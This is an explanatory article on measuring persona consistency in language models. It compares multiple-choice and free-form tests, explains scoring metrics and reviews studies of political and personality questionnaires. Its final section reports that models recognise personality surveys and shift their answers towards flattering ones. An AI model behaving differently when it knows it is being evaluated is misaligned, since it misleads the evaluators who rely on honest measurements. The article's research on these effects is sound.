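# Free-form versus multiple-choice evaluation of persona consistency in language models

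## What persona consistency means and how it is tested

Large language models write text by continuing a prompt, and that text has a recognisable character. It may be warm or curt, cautious or bold, left-wing or right-wing. Researchers call this pattern of traits, opinions and manner the model's persona. An assigned persona comes from an instruction ("you are a retired librarian") or from training on examples of a character. A model without an assigned persona still writes in a characteristic way, which is its default persona.

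Companies offer chatbots that play celebrities, educators try out language models as tutors, and social scientists use models in place of human respondents. All of these uses suffer if the model does not keep to its assigned persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated therapy patients who start out depressed and turn cheerful after a single exchange. Human and AI counsellors in training learn little from practising with such patients.

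Evaluators test persona consistency in two broad ways. In a multiple-choice test, the model must pick from listed answers, which may be points on a rating scale or courses of action in a scenario. In a free-form test, the model writes its own answer, in one reply or over a conversation, and a person or a program scores the text. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same model, and the difference is hard to interpret without knowing what each one measures.

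### Consistency and fidelity

Persona consistency is agreement among a persona's expressions, whereas persona fidelity is agreement between what a model does and the persona description it received. For example, if a model told to play a reserved, blunt accountant gushes about parties in every reply, the persona is consistent because the replies agree with one another, but its fidelity is poor because they don't match the description.

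In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) define fidelity similarly, as the extent to which behaviour reflects the target's psychological and stylistic characteristics, and distinguish it from factual recall. A model playing the accountant may name her employer correctly and still speak in a style that doesn't fit her.

A default persona can usually be judged only on consistency, because it has no description to match unless the developer has published one. It is also a useful baseline for measuring how much an assigned character changes a model's answers. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) made this comparison possible by running seven models as eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, and then again with no character.

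Abdulhai and colleagues measured two kinds of consistency in the same conversations. Their prompt-to-line score is the share of a model's lines that fit the persona description, and their line-to-line score is the share that fit everything the model has already said. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 0.992 line-to-line and 0.619 prompt-to-line, which means it almost never contradicted itself but nearly four in ten of its lines did not fit its assigned persona.

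Abdulhai and colleagues call both of these scores "consistency", and the wider literature is no more precise in its terms. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists six well-known role-play benchmarks and says they mainly test whether a model behaves consistently with a target identity, which is fidelity. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) uses the word "fidelity" and separates it from skills unrelated to the particular character, such as fluency.

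Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, define consistency more narrowly, as the absence of contradictions in what a persona asserts. They leave out speaking style, values and personality, arguing that real people are inconsistent in all of these. An extrovert, for example, may well prefer to stay at home. The objection has some merit. An accountant who hates parties but enjoys giving talks is still a coherent character, so evaluators should compare an imperfect score on a trait test with human scores before counting it as a failure.

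### Kinds of consistency

A claim of consistency has to name what the agreement runs across. Many of the tests borrow their traits from the standard model in personality psychology, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The accountant's reserve is low extraversion. Her bluntness is low agreeableness, a separate trait, and a test of extraversion should ignore it. For extraversion, evaluators can look for agreement:

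- across items of one trait: her answers about parties, small talk and phone calls all point the same way;
- across repeats: the same question gets the same answer later on, or in a new session;
- across wordings: the answer survives a new order of options, and flips when the statement does;
- across tasks: an essay, a social media post and a piece of advice show the same reserve;
- across turns: her fortieth reply fits her third (movement away from the starting persona is persona drift);
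- between self-report and behaviour: a model that describes itself as reserved also acts that way.

A model can pass one consistency test and fail another. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they agreed with 693 questionnaire statements. One small model, BLOOMZ-1B1, mostly kept its answers when the labels changed from yes/no to true/false, which looks like stability across wordings. But when the researchers reversed the meaning of the statements, its answers mostly failed to reverse. Someone who agrees both that she enjoys parties and that she does not enjoy them is showing a habit of agreeing rather than a view on parties.

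Of the 15 models Shu and colleagues tested, only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 on all four checks, where random answers would score about 0.5. These are old models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the same pitfall applies when testing any model. Psychologists' usual reliability statistics, such as Cronbach's alpha, measure agreement across different items. Shu and colleagues measured agreement across different ways of asking the same item, so neither check can replace the other.

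Personas can also score much lower on repeated questions than on other measures of consistency. Kim and colleagues questioned 63 people and ten personas from each of eight systems. They asked each one ten questions about age, work and family, then 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers, and finally the first ten again. People scored 0.90 on internal consistency and 0.94 on the retest. Personas from Character.ai, a commercial role-play service, scored 0.77 on internal consistency but only 0.46 on the retest, although their earlier answers were still in the conversation.

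Twin 2K 500, a system that imitates real survey respondents, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.95 on the retest and 0.53 on internal consistency. Kim and colleagues compute internal consistency as the harmonic mean of two rates, freedom from contradiction and willingness to give a substantive answer. Twin 2K 500 scored 0.98 on the first and 0.38 on the second, so it was mostly evasive. Without the second rate, a persona that refused every question would get a perfect score.

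A model's behaviour can be consistent across items but less consistent across tasks. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models thousands of scenarios, each with two courses of action. Within one kind of setting, two random halves of the scenarios yielded nearly the same behavioural profile (mean correlation 0.933). Profiles from different settings, such as when a model chose for itself and when it advised a user, correlated at 0.76 on average and 0.37 in the worst case.

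### The test formats, from least to most free

The accountant can sit a test of extraversion in at least six formats. The first three are multiple-choice.

A rating scale is the most restrictive format. Evaluators present a statement such as "I enjoy meeting new people" with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the accountant answers 2. They record only the number, so her answers can't show her bluntness. Questionnaires usually mix in reversed items. She might answer 5 to "I keep to myself at work", which evaluators subtract from 6 to get a score of 1. The trait score is the average of the item scores, here 1.5, near the introverted end.

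Forced choice offers two or more options, with no neutral option. In Shu and colleagues' version, the model reads a statement and must reply with only "Yes" or "No". They generated a single token (a word or part of a word) and took whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. The accountant answers "No" to "I like office parties". The score is the share of answers on the extraverted side. A model may also give no permitted answer. With Falcon-7B, another small model, one extra space after a colon cut the share of valid answers from 100% to zero. The evaluator then has to decide how to treat invalid answers, and that decision can change the score.

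In scenario-choice tests, the model chooses what it would do instead of describing what it is like. For example, a new client invites the accountant to dinner on the evening before an audit, and she can (A) go and get to know the team or (B) decline and read the accounts at home. She picks B. Liu and colleagues built 3,200 items of this general type, covering 20 behavioural patterns, including risk-taking, orderliness and conformity but not extraversion itself. A parser assigns each response to one of two poles, and the score is the percentage at the high pole. The item writers had to make both options sensible, because otherwise a model could just pick the nicer one.

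Liu and colleagues also argue against letting the model write freely, because a free reply may reflect the trait under test, general helpfulness, a tendency to present itself favorably or a habit of style, and the evaluator cannot easily tell which. This is a fair argument for listed options, but they limit the model to actions that somebody else has thought of.

A free-form test can ask for a single written answer, with no list of options. Asked for a social media post about her weekend, the accountant writes: "Finished the quarterly accounts. Nobody called. Good." An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text against a rubric, usually then scores the answer, though its reliability is a separate question. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) had GPT-4o label essays, posts and chat replies on traits such as introversion or extraversion,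 with a confidence from 1 to 4. They treated a confidence of 1 or 2 as neutral.

To turn labels into a consistency score, Reusens and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how scattered a set of labels is:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and |X| is the number of possible labels. The result ranges from 0, when every response gets the same label, to 1, when the labels are evenly spread. Suppose the accountant writes ten posts and the judge labels seven introverted, one extraverted and two neutral. Neutral labels count as random guesses, so they are split evenly between introverted and extraverted, giving shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is then about 0.72, which is high for a character that looks fairly steady.

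Entropy does not show which label was most common, so the accountant would get a perfect score of 0 for ten gushing posts. Reusens and colleagues therefore also report an average position between the two poles. Their entropy score also misses inconsistency between tasks, because they compute it within each task before averaging over tasks. A persona that was always introverted in essays and always extraverted in posts would still score 0.

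Li and colleagues instead score a free-form answer for fidelity. Their judge answers a multiple-choice question about the reply, labelling it aligned with the persona, indeterminate or contradictory. It does this separately for how the reply frames the task, treats the other person and uses language. For the accountant, a curt stance towards the reader would be "aligned" and a warm one "contradictory". The score is the average probability of "aligned" over the three dimensions, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.7.

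An interview turns questionnaire items into open questions. For example, a model playing a character might be asked "Do you like being around people?" and reply "Not much. I have work to do." Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for role-playing models in *InCharacter* and applied it to 32 characters on 14 psychological scales. At best, the measured personalities matched people's perceptions of the characters with 80.7% accuracy.

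A judge again converts the answers to numbers. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) includes an instruction for the judge to rate the matching questionnaire item based on the character's answer, using a five-point scale for a Big Five test. If the judge rates the accountant 2 for extraversion and her character's reference profile has 1, the error is one point out of a possible four, or 0.25. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report fidelity to personality traits as an average error of this kind, where lower is better.

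Long conversations constrain the model least and give the evaluator the most text to assess. Abdulhai and colleagues let two models talk for 10 to 60 turns, and a judge marked each line 1 or 0. For the prompt-to-line score, the judge compares each line with the persona description. For the line-to-line score, it compares each line with every earlier one and gives a 0 for even one contradiction. If the accountant gives four terse replies about disliking company and then offers to host the office party in the fifth, four of her five lines fit the description, so her prompt-to-line score is 0.8. The line-to-line score leaves out her first line, which has nothing before it to contradict. Three of the remaining four lines pass, so that score is 0.75.

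Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, style and staying in character. They also cut every dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. An evaluator can therefore ask the accountant about parties at rounds 0, 50 and 100 and attribute any change in her answer to the conversation in between.

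### Three changes at once

Moving from multiple choice to free text usually changes what the question is about, how the model answers and how the answer is scored, all at once. The accountant's questionnaire collects a self-description as a number and scores it with a fixed key. Her weekend post is a sample of behaviour, written in prose and scored by a judge. If she scores 1.5 on the questionnaire but her posts read as chatty, there are at least three possible explanations. The model's behaviour may differ from its self-description. The listed options may have led it to an answer that it would not have written unprompted. Or the judge may have wrongly treated an exclamation mark as a sign of sociability.

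Reusens and colleagues find that consistency is higher in more structured tasks. This may well be right, but their comparison can't separate the effects of task structure and scoring method, because they scored the surveys with the surveys' own keys and everything else with GPT-4o.

Other designs hold part of the test constant. The interview of Wang and colleagues keeps the questionnaire's subject, self-description, but changes how the model answers and how the answers are scored. Liu and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They compare questionnaire ratings with scenario choices, so the model picks from a list both times, but the subject changes from self-description to action. The match is imperfect, because a choice between two options replaces the rating scale. The two sets of scores differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. A gap between a questionnaire and a conversation is therefore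 weak evidence about the effect of answer format, because a gap of that size can appear without any free text.

To isolate the effect of the answer format, an evaluator would ask the accountant the same question, such as "Do you enjoy office parties?", once with options and once without, and have human readers match her written replies to the same options. The scoring would still differ slightly between the two formats because only the written replies need interpretation, but the readers' disagreements give some idea of how much of the difference in results comes from that interpretation.

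## How being made to choose changes the answer

A multiple-choice test lists the possible answers and usually instructs the model to pick one and write nothing else. Researchers have varied both instructions, mostly with questionnaires about politics and values, and the answers often changed. Some of the disagreement between results comes from how the evaluator reads the model's choice.

### Reading a choice from letters or from text

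Before writing each token, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose an evaluator asks the accountant whether she enjoys office parties and lists A (yes) and B (no). The cheapest way to get an answer is to look up the logits of "A" and "B" at the point where her reply would begin, without generating a reply at all. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, give the usual formula for turning these scores into probabilities, a softmax over the option letters alone:

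P(i) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Here l_i is the logit of letter i, and the sum runs only over the listed letters, which can make the result misleading. Suppose the model would begin its reply with "A" (yes) 2% of the time, "B" (no) 1% of the time, and some other word the remaining 97%. The formula discards the 97% and returns 67% yes and 33% no. If nearly all of the discarded replies would have been "Honestly, I'd rather stay at home", the multiple-choice answer is the opposite of the free-form one.

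Alternatively, the model can write its own reply, and a rule or a classifier can match the text to an option. An option's probability is then estimated as the share of replies that match it. Small samples can miss rarer answers. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never turning up in five replies at a common sampling setting. They split replies that match no option evenly among all the options, which makes an evasive model look undecided.

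A compromise between the two uses the model's probabilities for the whole option ("A. Strongly agree") rather than for the letter alone. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, so each option's share is its inverse perplexity divided by the sum of the inverse perplexities of all the options.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the answer it writes. They put 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys to six instruction-tuned models, which are text predictors trained further to act as assistants. They asked each question ten times with the options in a different order. The instructions ranged from a mild request to select one option to an order to start the answer with a single letter. The letter and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat,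 a small open model, and in 13.3% for the version with ten times as many parameters.

Refusals account for a good part of the mismatch between written answers and letter probabilities. Llama2-7b-Chat declined to answer about half of the questions in writing, while its letter probabilities could still point to an option. But mismatches remained where the model did answer, and one cause was an instruction that showed the desired format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C". With that example, the letter probabilities gave C for about 85% of Llama2-70b-Chat's answers, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction without an example. The written answers were spread more evenly. An evaluator who looked only at the letters would have found a very consistent preference for the third option, regardless of its content.

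Written answers were also steadier when the order of the options changed. Wang and colleagues computed the entropy of the answers across the ten orders. For Llama2-7b-Chat under the mildest instruction, it was 1.19 for letters and 0.41 for text. They report an advantage for text in five of the six models, although the two were practically tied for one of the five, Mistral-7b v0.1. The Llama2-7b-Chat result may also overstate how consistent the text answers were, because repeated refusals count as agreement.

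All six are early models, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones, so the rates probably don't apply to current models. The mismatch can still occur in current models because a letter's probability describes only the start of a reply, and a model that opens with a preamble can go on to give a different answer.

Answers read from the text can still vary with the format of the prompt. Shen and colleagues compared letters, perplexity and written text on questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. They changed the style of the prompt, reversed the assignment of letters to options, and replaced the letters with digits. The answers varied widely under all three readings, even though none of these changes alters the question. *GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values, cites their study as evidence that perplexity is the most robust of the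 three, contrary to earlier work that favoured text. It also reports a more worrying result from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected for models' bias towards particular labels and positions and found that the survey answers moved towards uniformly random.

Shen and colleagues note that a method which always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but uninformative, so they also checked whether answers change when they should. Giving the model a persona from a particular country had little effect on its written answers, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to create a persona that way.

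### Taking the constraints away

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) loosened the constraints on how models could answer the Political Compass Test, one at a time. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

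Röttger and colleagues first listed the four options without telling the models to pick one. Of ten models, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the other GPT model gave only one. The Llama2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of propositions, and the two Mistral models to 75.8% and 71.0%.

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Most replies discussed the proposition anyway, with 63 arguing both sides and 22 arguing one. Only six were refusals. These replies are useful data, because a model that reliably disclaims any opinion and then sets out both sides has a consistent default persona, even though the test cannot record it.

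Four prompts then put increasing pressure on the models to choose. The first told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick an option, the third that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well. Mistral-7b v0.1 gave valid answers 100% of the time with all four prompts. The GPT-3.5 models did so at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers, even when threats were included. The Llama2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats were added. A comparison of models' politics by this method therefore includes only the models that comply, and which models comply depends partly on the prompt.

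To test the effect of wording, Röttger and colleagues kept the two most compliant models and one of the forcing prompts, and changed only the opening question ("What is your opinion on…", "What is your view on…"). Each result is an economic score followed by a social score, with negative values meaning left and libertarian respectively. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) between two other wordings. Both shifts exceed the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

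Rewording the prompt also reversed individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. However, both models remained in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording, and their answers to most propositions did not change sides.

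The final experiment removed the list of options. In ten versions of the prompt, the same two models had to express an opinion on each proposition in a setting such as a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing in most of the multiple-choice versions to disagreeing in most of the written ones on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23, while no proposition changed in the opposite direction.

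Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian views. Most changes went from left to right on economic propositions (66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral) and towards the libertarian side on social ones (84.6% and 69.2%). However, the one-way pattern suggests that the models may simply tend to agree when they tick an answer and disagree when they write one. If so, the political direction of the shift depends only on how the test's propositions are worded. Human readers labelled 79% of the 200 sampled written replies as disagreement. The researchers themselves point out that the same tendency may explain why the written answers contradicted one another slightly less often than the ticked ones.

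This experiment also made the models choose, because its writing prompts told them to clearly agree or disagree so that the two formats would be comparable. The result is good evidence that a model can tick one answer and write the opposite, but it does not show what the models would write if they were not told to take a stance. The replies to the unforced test suggest that much of that writing would have argued for both sides. The task changed as well, since writing a blog post for a user is not quite the same as stating one's own opinion.

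### More prompts and larger models

Two later studies tried many more variations. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, objected that the Political Compass Test has little documentation and contains loaded and irrelevant items. They added statements from the World Values Survey, for a total of 89, and used each statement in its original, reworded and politically reversed forms. Of their ten prompts, one required a rating from 1 to 5 and nine let the model write freely. They ran every combination three times on each of 11 models and collected 88,110 responses.

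Their measure of political bias compares agreement with disagreement on each side:

bias = [(A_right − D_right) − (A_left − D_left)] / 2

A and D are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with statements from that side, leaving out unrelated answers. The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% and disagrees with 20% of left-wing statements, and agrees with 20% and disagrees with 60% of right-wing statements, its score is (−0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.45. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing does not count as ideology.

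For eight of the 11 models, the rating prompt produced a score far from the average of the other prompts, but not always in the same direction. The rating prompt made falcon-7b-instruct look more right-wing and llama-2-13b-chat more left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues conclude that a constrained format very probably misses a model's real level of bias.

That conclusion goes a little too far because it treats the average over the other prompts as the real level, and no single prompt may come close to that average. When the researchers presented only the statement, with no question, the models were also free to write, yet the score was far from the average in all but one of them. Faulborn and colleagues report that constrained answers produced the larger shifts, but some of the gap is ordinary sensitivity to prompts. The scoring also differed, since a fixed rule converted the digits and a classifier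 scored the prose. The researchers dropped about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low.

A model's side of the spectrum was more stable than its exact position. No prompt moved an instruction-tuned model to the other side. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing moved the models' positions a long way, but not out of their quadrant.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested the personality of 25 open models with between 1 billion and more than 600 billion parameters. Using their framework, PERSIST, they collected over two million responses. The models rated 71 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers shuffled the statements into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement.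 In most experiments, they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies.

Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that rates a statement 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Tosato and colleagues regard this variation as a serious obstacle to safe deployment. It is troubling in a system with the randomness switched off, but the persona would still be recognisable. The study's human norms describe differences between people, so they can't show how much one person's ratings would vary over 250 sittings. The larger models may also have been steadier partly because their scores were more extreme, and a rating near the end of the scale has less room to move.

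PERSIST presents statements one at a time, and the model normally sees its earlier ratings. Without that history, each statement stands alone and question order has no effect, so Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of history by comparing paraphrased statements with and without it. With history, ratings varied more in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less in the four larger ones. Four models is a small sample, and they may have matched new ratings to old ones, which would make their answers agree without showing that the trait was there at the start.

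Asking the models to reason before answering also backfired, making their ratings vary more from run to run. Yet most models in two of the families assigned a higher probability to each rating they gave, so a high probability for the chosen option is a poor sign of a stable persona. The ratings varied just as much after the researchers rewrote statements that make no sense for software, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", so those statements don't explain the variation.

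PERSIST measures how stable forced answers are under small changes, but it does not directly test the effect of forcing. Its prompts require a single digit and tell the model to guess if unsure. At most 0.35% of runs in any experiment contained an invalid answer.

### Assigned personas

Most of these results concern default personas, but PERSIST also had its models play a few characters. The models gave steadier ratings as a Buddhist monk or a teacher than as the ordinary assistant, and less steady ones as a persona with schizophrenia. According to the abstract, "misaligned personas" vary more in general, but the increase for the antisocial persona was not statistically significant.

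In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested assigned personas on a larger scale, though with a different kind of question. They gave five open models 41 personas, such as a biologist, a Republican and a disabled person, and asked about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to social norms. They combined four phrasings of the persona, four phrasings of the task and three temperatures, for a total of 48 settings. They measured a persona's effect only by which questions the model got right. A biologist should do well in biology, for example, but a persona's race should not affect how well it does in mathematics.

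Guerra-Solano and Li define three kinds of instability. Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings:

I_A(p) = mean over all pairs of settings of |Acc(p; s_i) − Acc(p; s_j)|

Outcome instability tracks how much a persona's rank among the 41 moves, with more weight on settings in which the personas differ more. Question instability looks at individual answers:

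I_Q = 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one setting)

They compute the ratio for each persona and average it over all 41. The results for accuracy and for individual questions were:

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy instability (points) | Question instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 99.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 98.6 |
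| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 52.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy differed by only about one point between settings, even though its answers to individual questions often changed. Of the questions that a typical persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it missed more than half in at least one other. The two smallest models were almost completely unstable, but this is less informative because a model that guesses will almost never get the same question right 48 times.

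Task phrasing mattered more than persona phrasing or temperature. Formats that asked for an explanation were the least stable, much as reasoning made ratings less stable in PERSIST. The type of persona made little difference. When Guerra-Solano and Li compared a stable setting with an unstable one, the best and worst personas changed. Researchers use such rankings to argue that a model is biased against a group, but a ranking from one prompt is weak evidence for that. The study is less informative about traits because it measured accuracy, which does not show a persona's manner.

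### What a forced answer is evidence of

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, its choice is poor evidence about the model. This argument relies on several claims that need to be checked separately.

In early 2024, most models usually declined to choose an option when they weren't forced to, though the two from Mistral chose one about three-quarters of the time. Later studies don't show whether newer models still decline, because their rating prompts all ask for a number. The early 2024 pattern also concerns models without an assigned persona. A model playing an accountant with a set temperament and view on parties has less reason to reply that an AI has no opinions. Whether models with assigned personas decline as often as those without would need to be tested separately.

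The argument also assumes that pressure creates an answer instead of revealing one, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Röttger and colleagues state that answers change with the method of forcing, but their comparison of the four forcing prompts counts how many answers were valid, not whether a model switched sides between prompts. The dramatic reversals came from rewording the question and from moving to written text, with the forcing held constant. A more direct test would check whether the forced choices agreed with the unforced replies that argued for one side. Where the unforced reply argued both sides, the model may have no answer to reveal, in which case the forced choice shows only how it responds to an order to choose.

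A forced answer could still be useful if it predicted how the model responds when it isn't forced to choose. Published findings on this are split. *GYROval* cites Moore and colleagues for relatively consistent results across multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and Kabir and colleagues for cultural alignment effects that were stronger without closed options. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that values inferred from questionnaires frequently diverge from those in open-ended interactions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on roughly a third of the propositions and did not flip on the others. A forced answer therefore seems to predict roughly which side a model will take, but it predicts poorly how strongly the model leans that way.

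The remaining claim, that real users don't force models to choose, is right for ordinary conversation and is the main reason to prefer tests that resemble it. But some applications do force a choice. A company may have a model rate CVs in the role of a hiring manager, and a researcher may have one sort texts into fixed categories. Simulated surveys do the same. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses World Values Survey items to question its simulated respondents, including one on how much the respondent trusts people of another religion. In such cases the user needs the selected option, and it doesn't matter that the same model would have written a balanced essay if allowed to answer freely.

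This reply shows that forced choice is not inherently flawed. It also makes the instability more serious, because a small shift in wording may matter little in a chat but changes the data in a simulated survey. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind survey-based tests of cultural alignment: that the result doesn't depend on the design of the test, that alignment on a few issues extends to others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. Their tests revealed significant limits to the survey approach.

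Forced formats are still common. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews value surveys of language models, most of which ask for categorical answers, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) prompts models for a whole number, 20 times per question. Repeating an identical prompt captures random variation but not the effect of wording. Before using a model as a survey respondent, researchers should test it with the prompt and the method of reading answers that the real study will use, then test it again with the questions reworded and the options reordered. If rewording changes the answers more than changing the persona does, the simulated difference between two groups is not worth reporting.

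## Why questionnaires can overstate consistency

Personality questionnaires include several items per trait because any single answer is unreliable. If the accountant gives low ratings to parties, small talk and phone calls, psychologists have more reason to treat the total as a measure of her extraversion. A language model can produce the same agreement by identifying which trait the items are about and answering them all accordingly.

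### Cronbach's alpha and the usual inference

Psychologists call agreement among the items of one trait internal consistency, and they usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ V_i / V_total)

Here k is the number of items, V_i is the variance of the ratings for item i across respondents, and V_total is the variance of the respondents' total scores. Suppose four characters rate three extraversion items from 1 to 5:

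| Character | Parties | Small talk | Phone calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Librarian | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Teacher | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Sales manager | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The item variances are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 14.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. If the items were unrelated, high ratings on some would tend to cancel out low ratings on others, so the variance of the totals would be close to the sum of the item variances and alpha would be close to 0.

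Cronbach's alpha is calculated from differences among respondents, so it can't be calculated for a single model answering once. Researchers get around this by counting repeated runs, or the same model under different instructions, as separate respondents. If the instructions assign different characters, a high alpha mostly shows that the model applied each description consistently across the items, which is little evidence about its default persona.

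Shu and colleagues explain that psychologists use such scores to judge whether a person is answering at random or has some stable trait behind the answers. They cite Serapio-García and colleagues, who extend this reasoning to language models and find the models' personality scores reliable. Similarly, the review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* reports that commercial models give distinct and reproducible answers to repeated personality tests, and suggests that training leaves "personality-like" regularities in them.

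The inference is reasonable for people, most of whom have never seen the scoring key, but a language model's training data may well include the questionnaire, the key and hundreds of papers about both.

### Recognising the test

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for familiarity with four popular questionnaires. The researchers showed each model an item and a list of traits and asked which trait the item measured. The models averaged 0.94 on F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, while guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. In another task, the researchers gave a target score for an item and asked for the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

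Han and colleagues take these results as evidence of contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the models' training data. That is plausible for GPT-5, which supplied the missing keyword in 79% of items. The average model did so in 39%, and its attempts to recall whole items were no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the trait. But a model can recognise that "is talkative" concerns extraversion without having memorised the item. The study shows that models can recognise what is being measured and adjust their answers on request, but it does not test whether they do so without being asked.

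In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. As the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the direction people regard as better.

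Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as asking five items at once, even when it saw only one item. This suggests that larger batches shift the scores more likely because the model recognizes the survey than because it sees more of its own earlier ratings. The shift also persisted when the items were paraphrased and when their order was random. It appeared in every model tested, though it was small in some, such as Llama 2.

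Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that put the respondent in a good light, can inflate internal consistency. Reversed items help detect a model that agrees with everything, but not one that always picks the more flattering answer. Such a model will agree that it enjoys company and disagree that it avoids company. Both answers count towards extraversion, so the trait looks coherent.

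Alpha was high in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. The second figure is odd for a questionnaire meant to measure five separate traits. A general tendency to choose desirable answers could produce it, although with 100 items, an alpha that high requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.12.

When the researchers negated every item, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. This may be because a habit of agreeing accounted for part of the original shift, or because negated items are harder to recognise.

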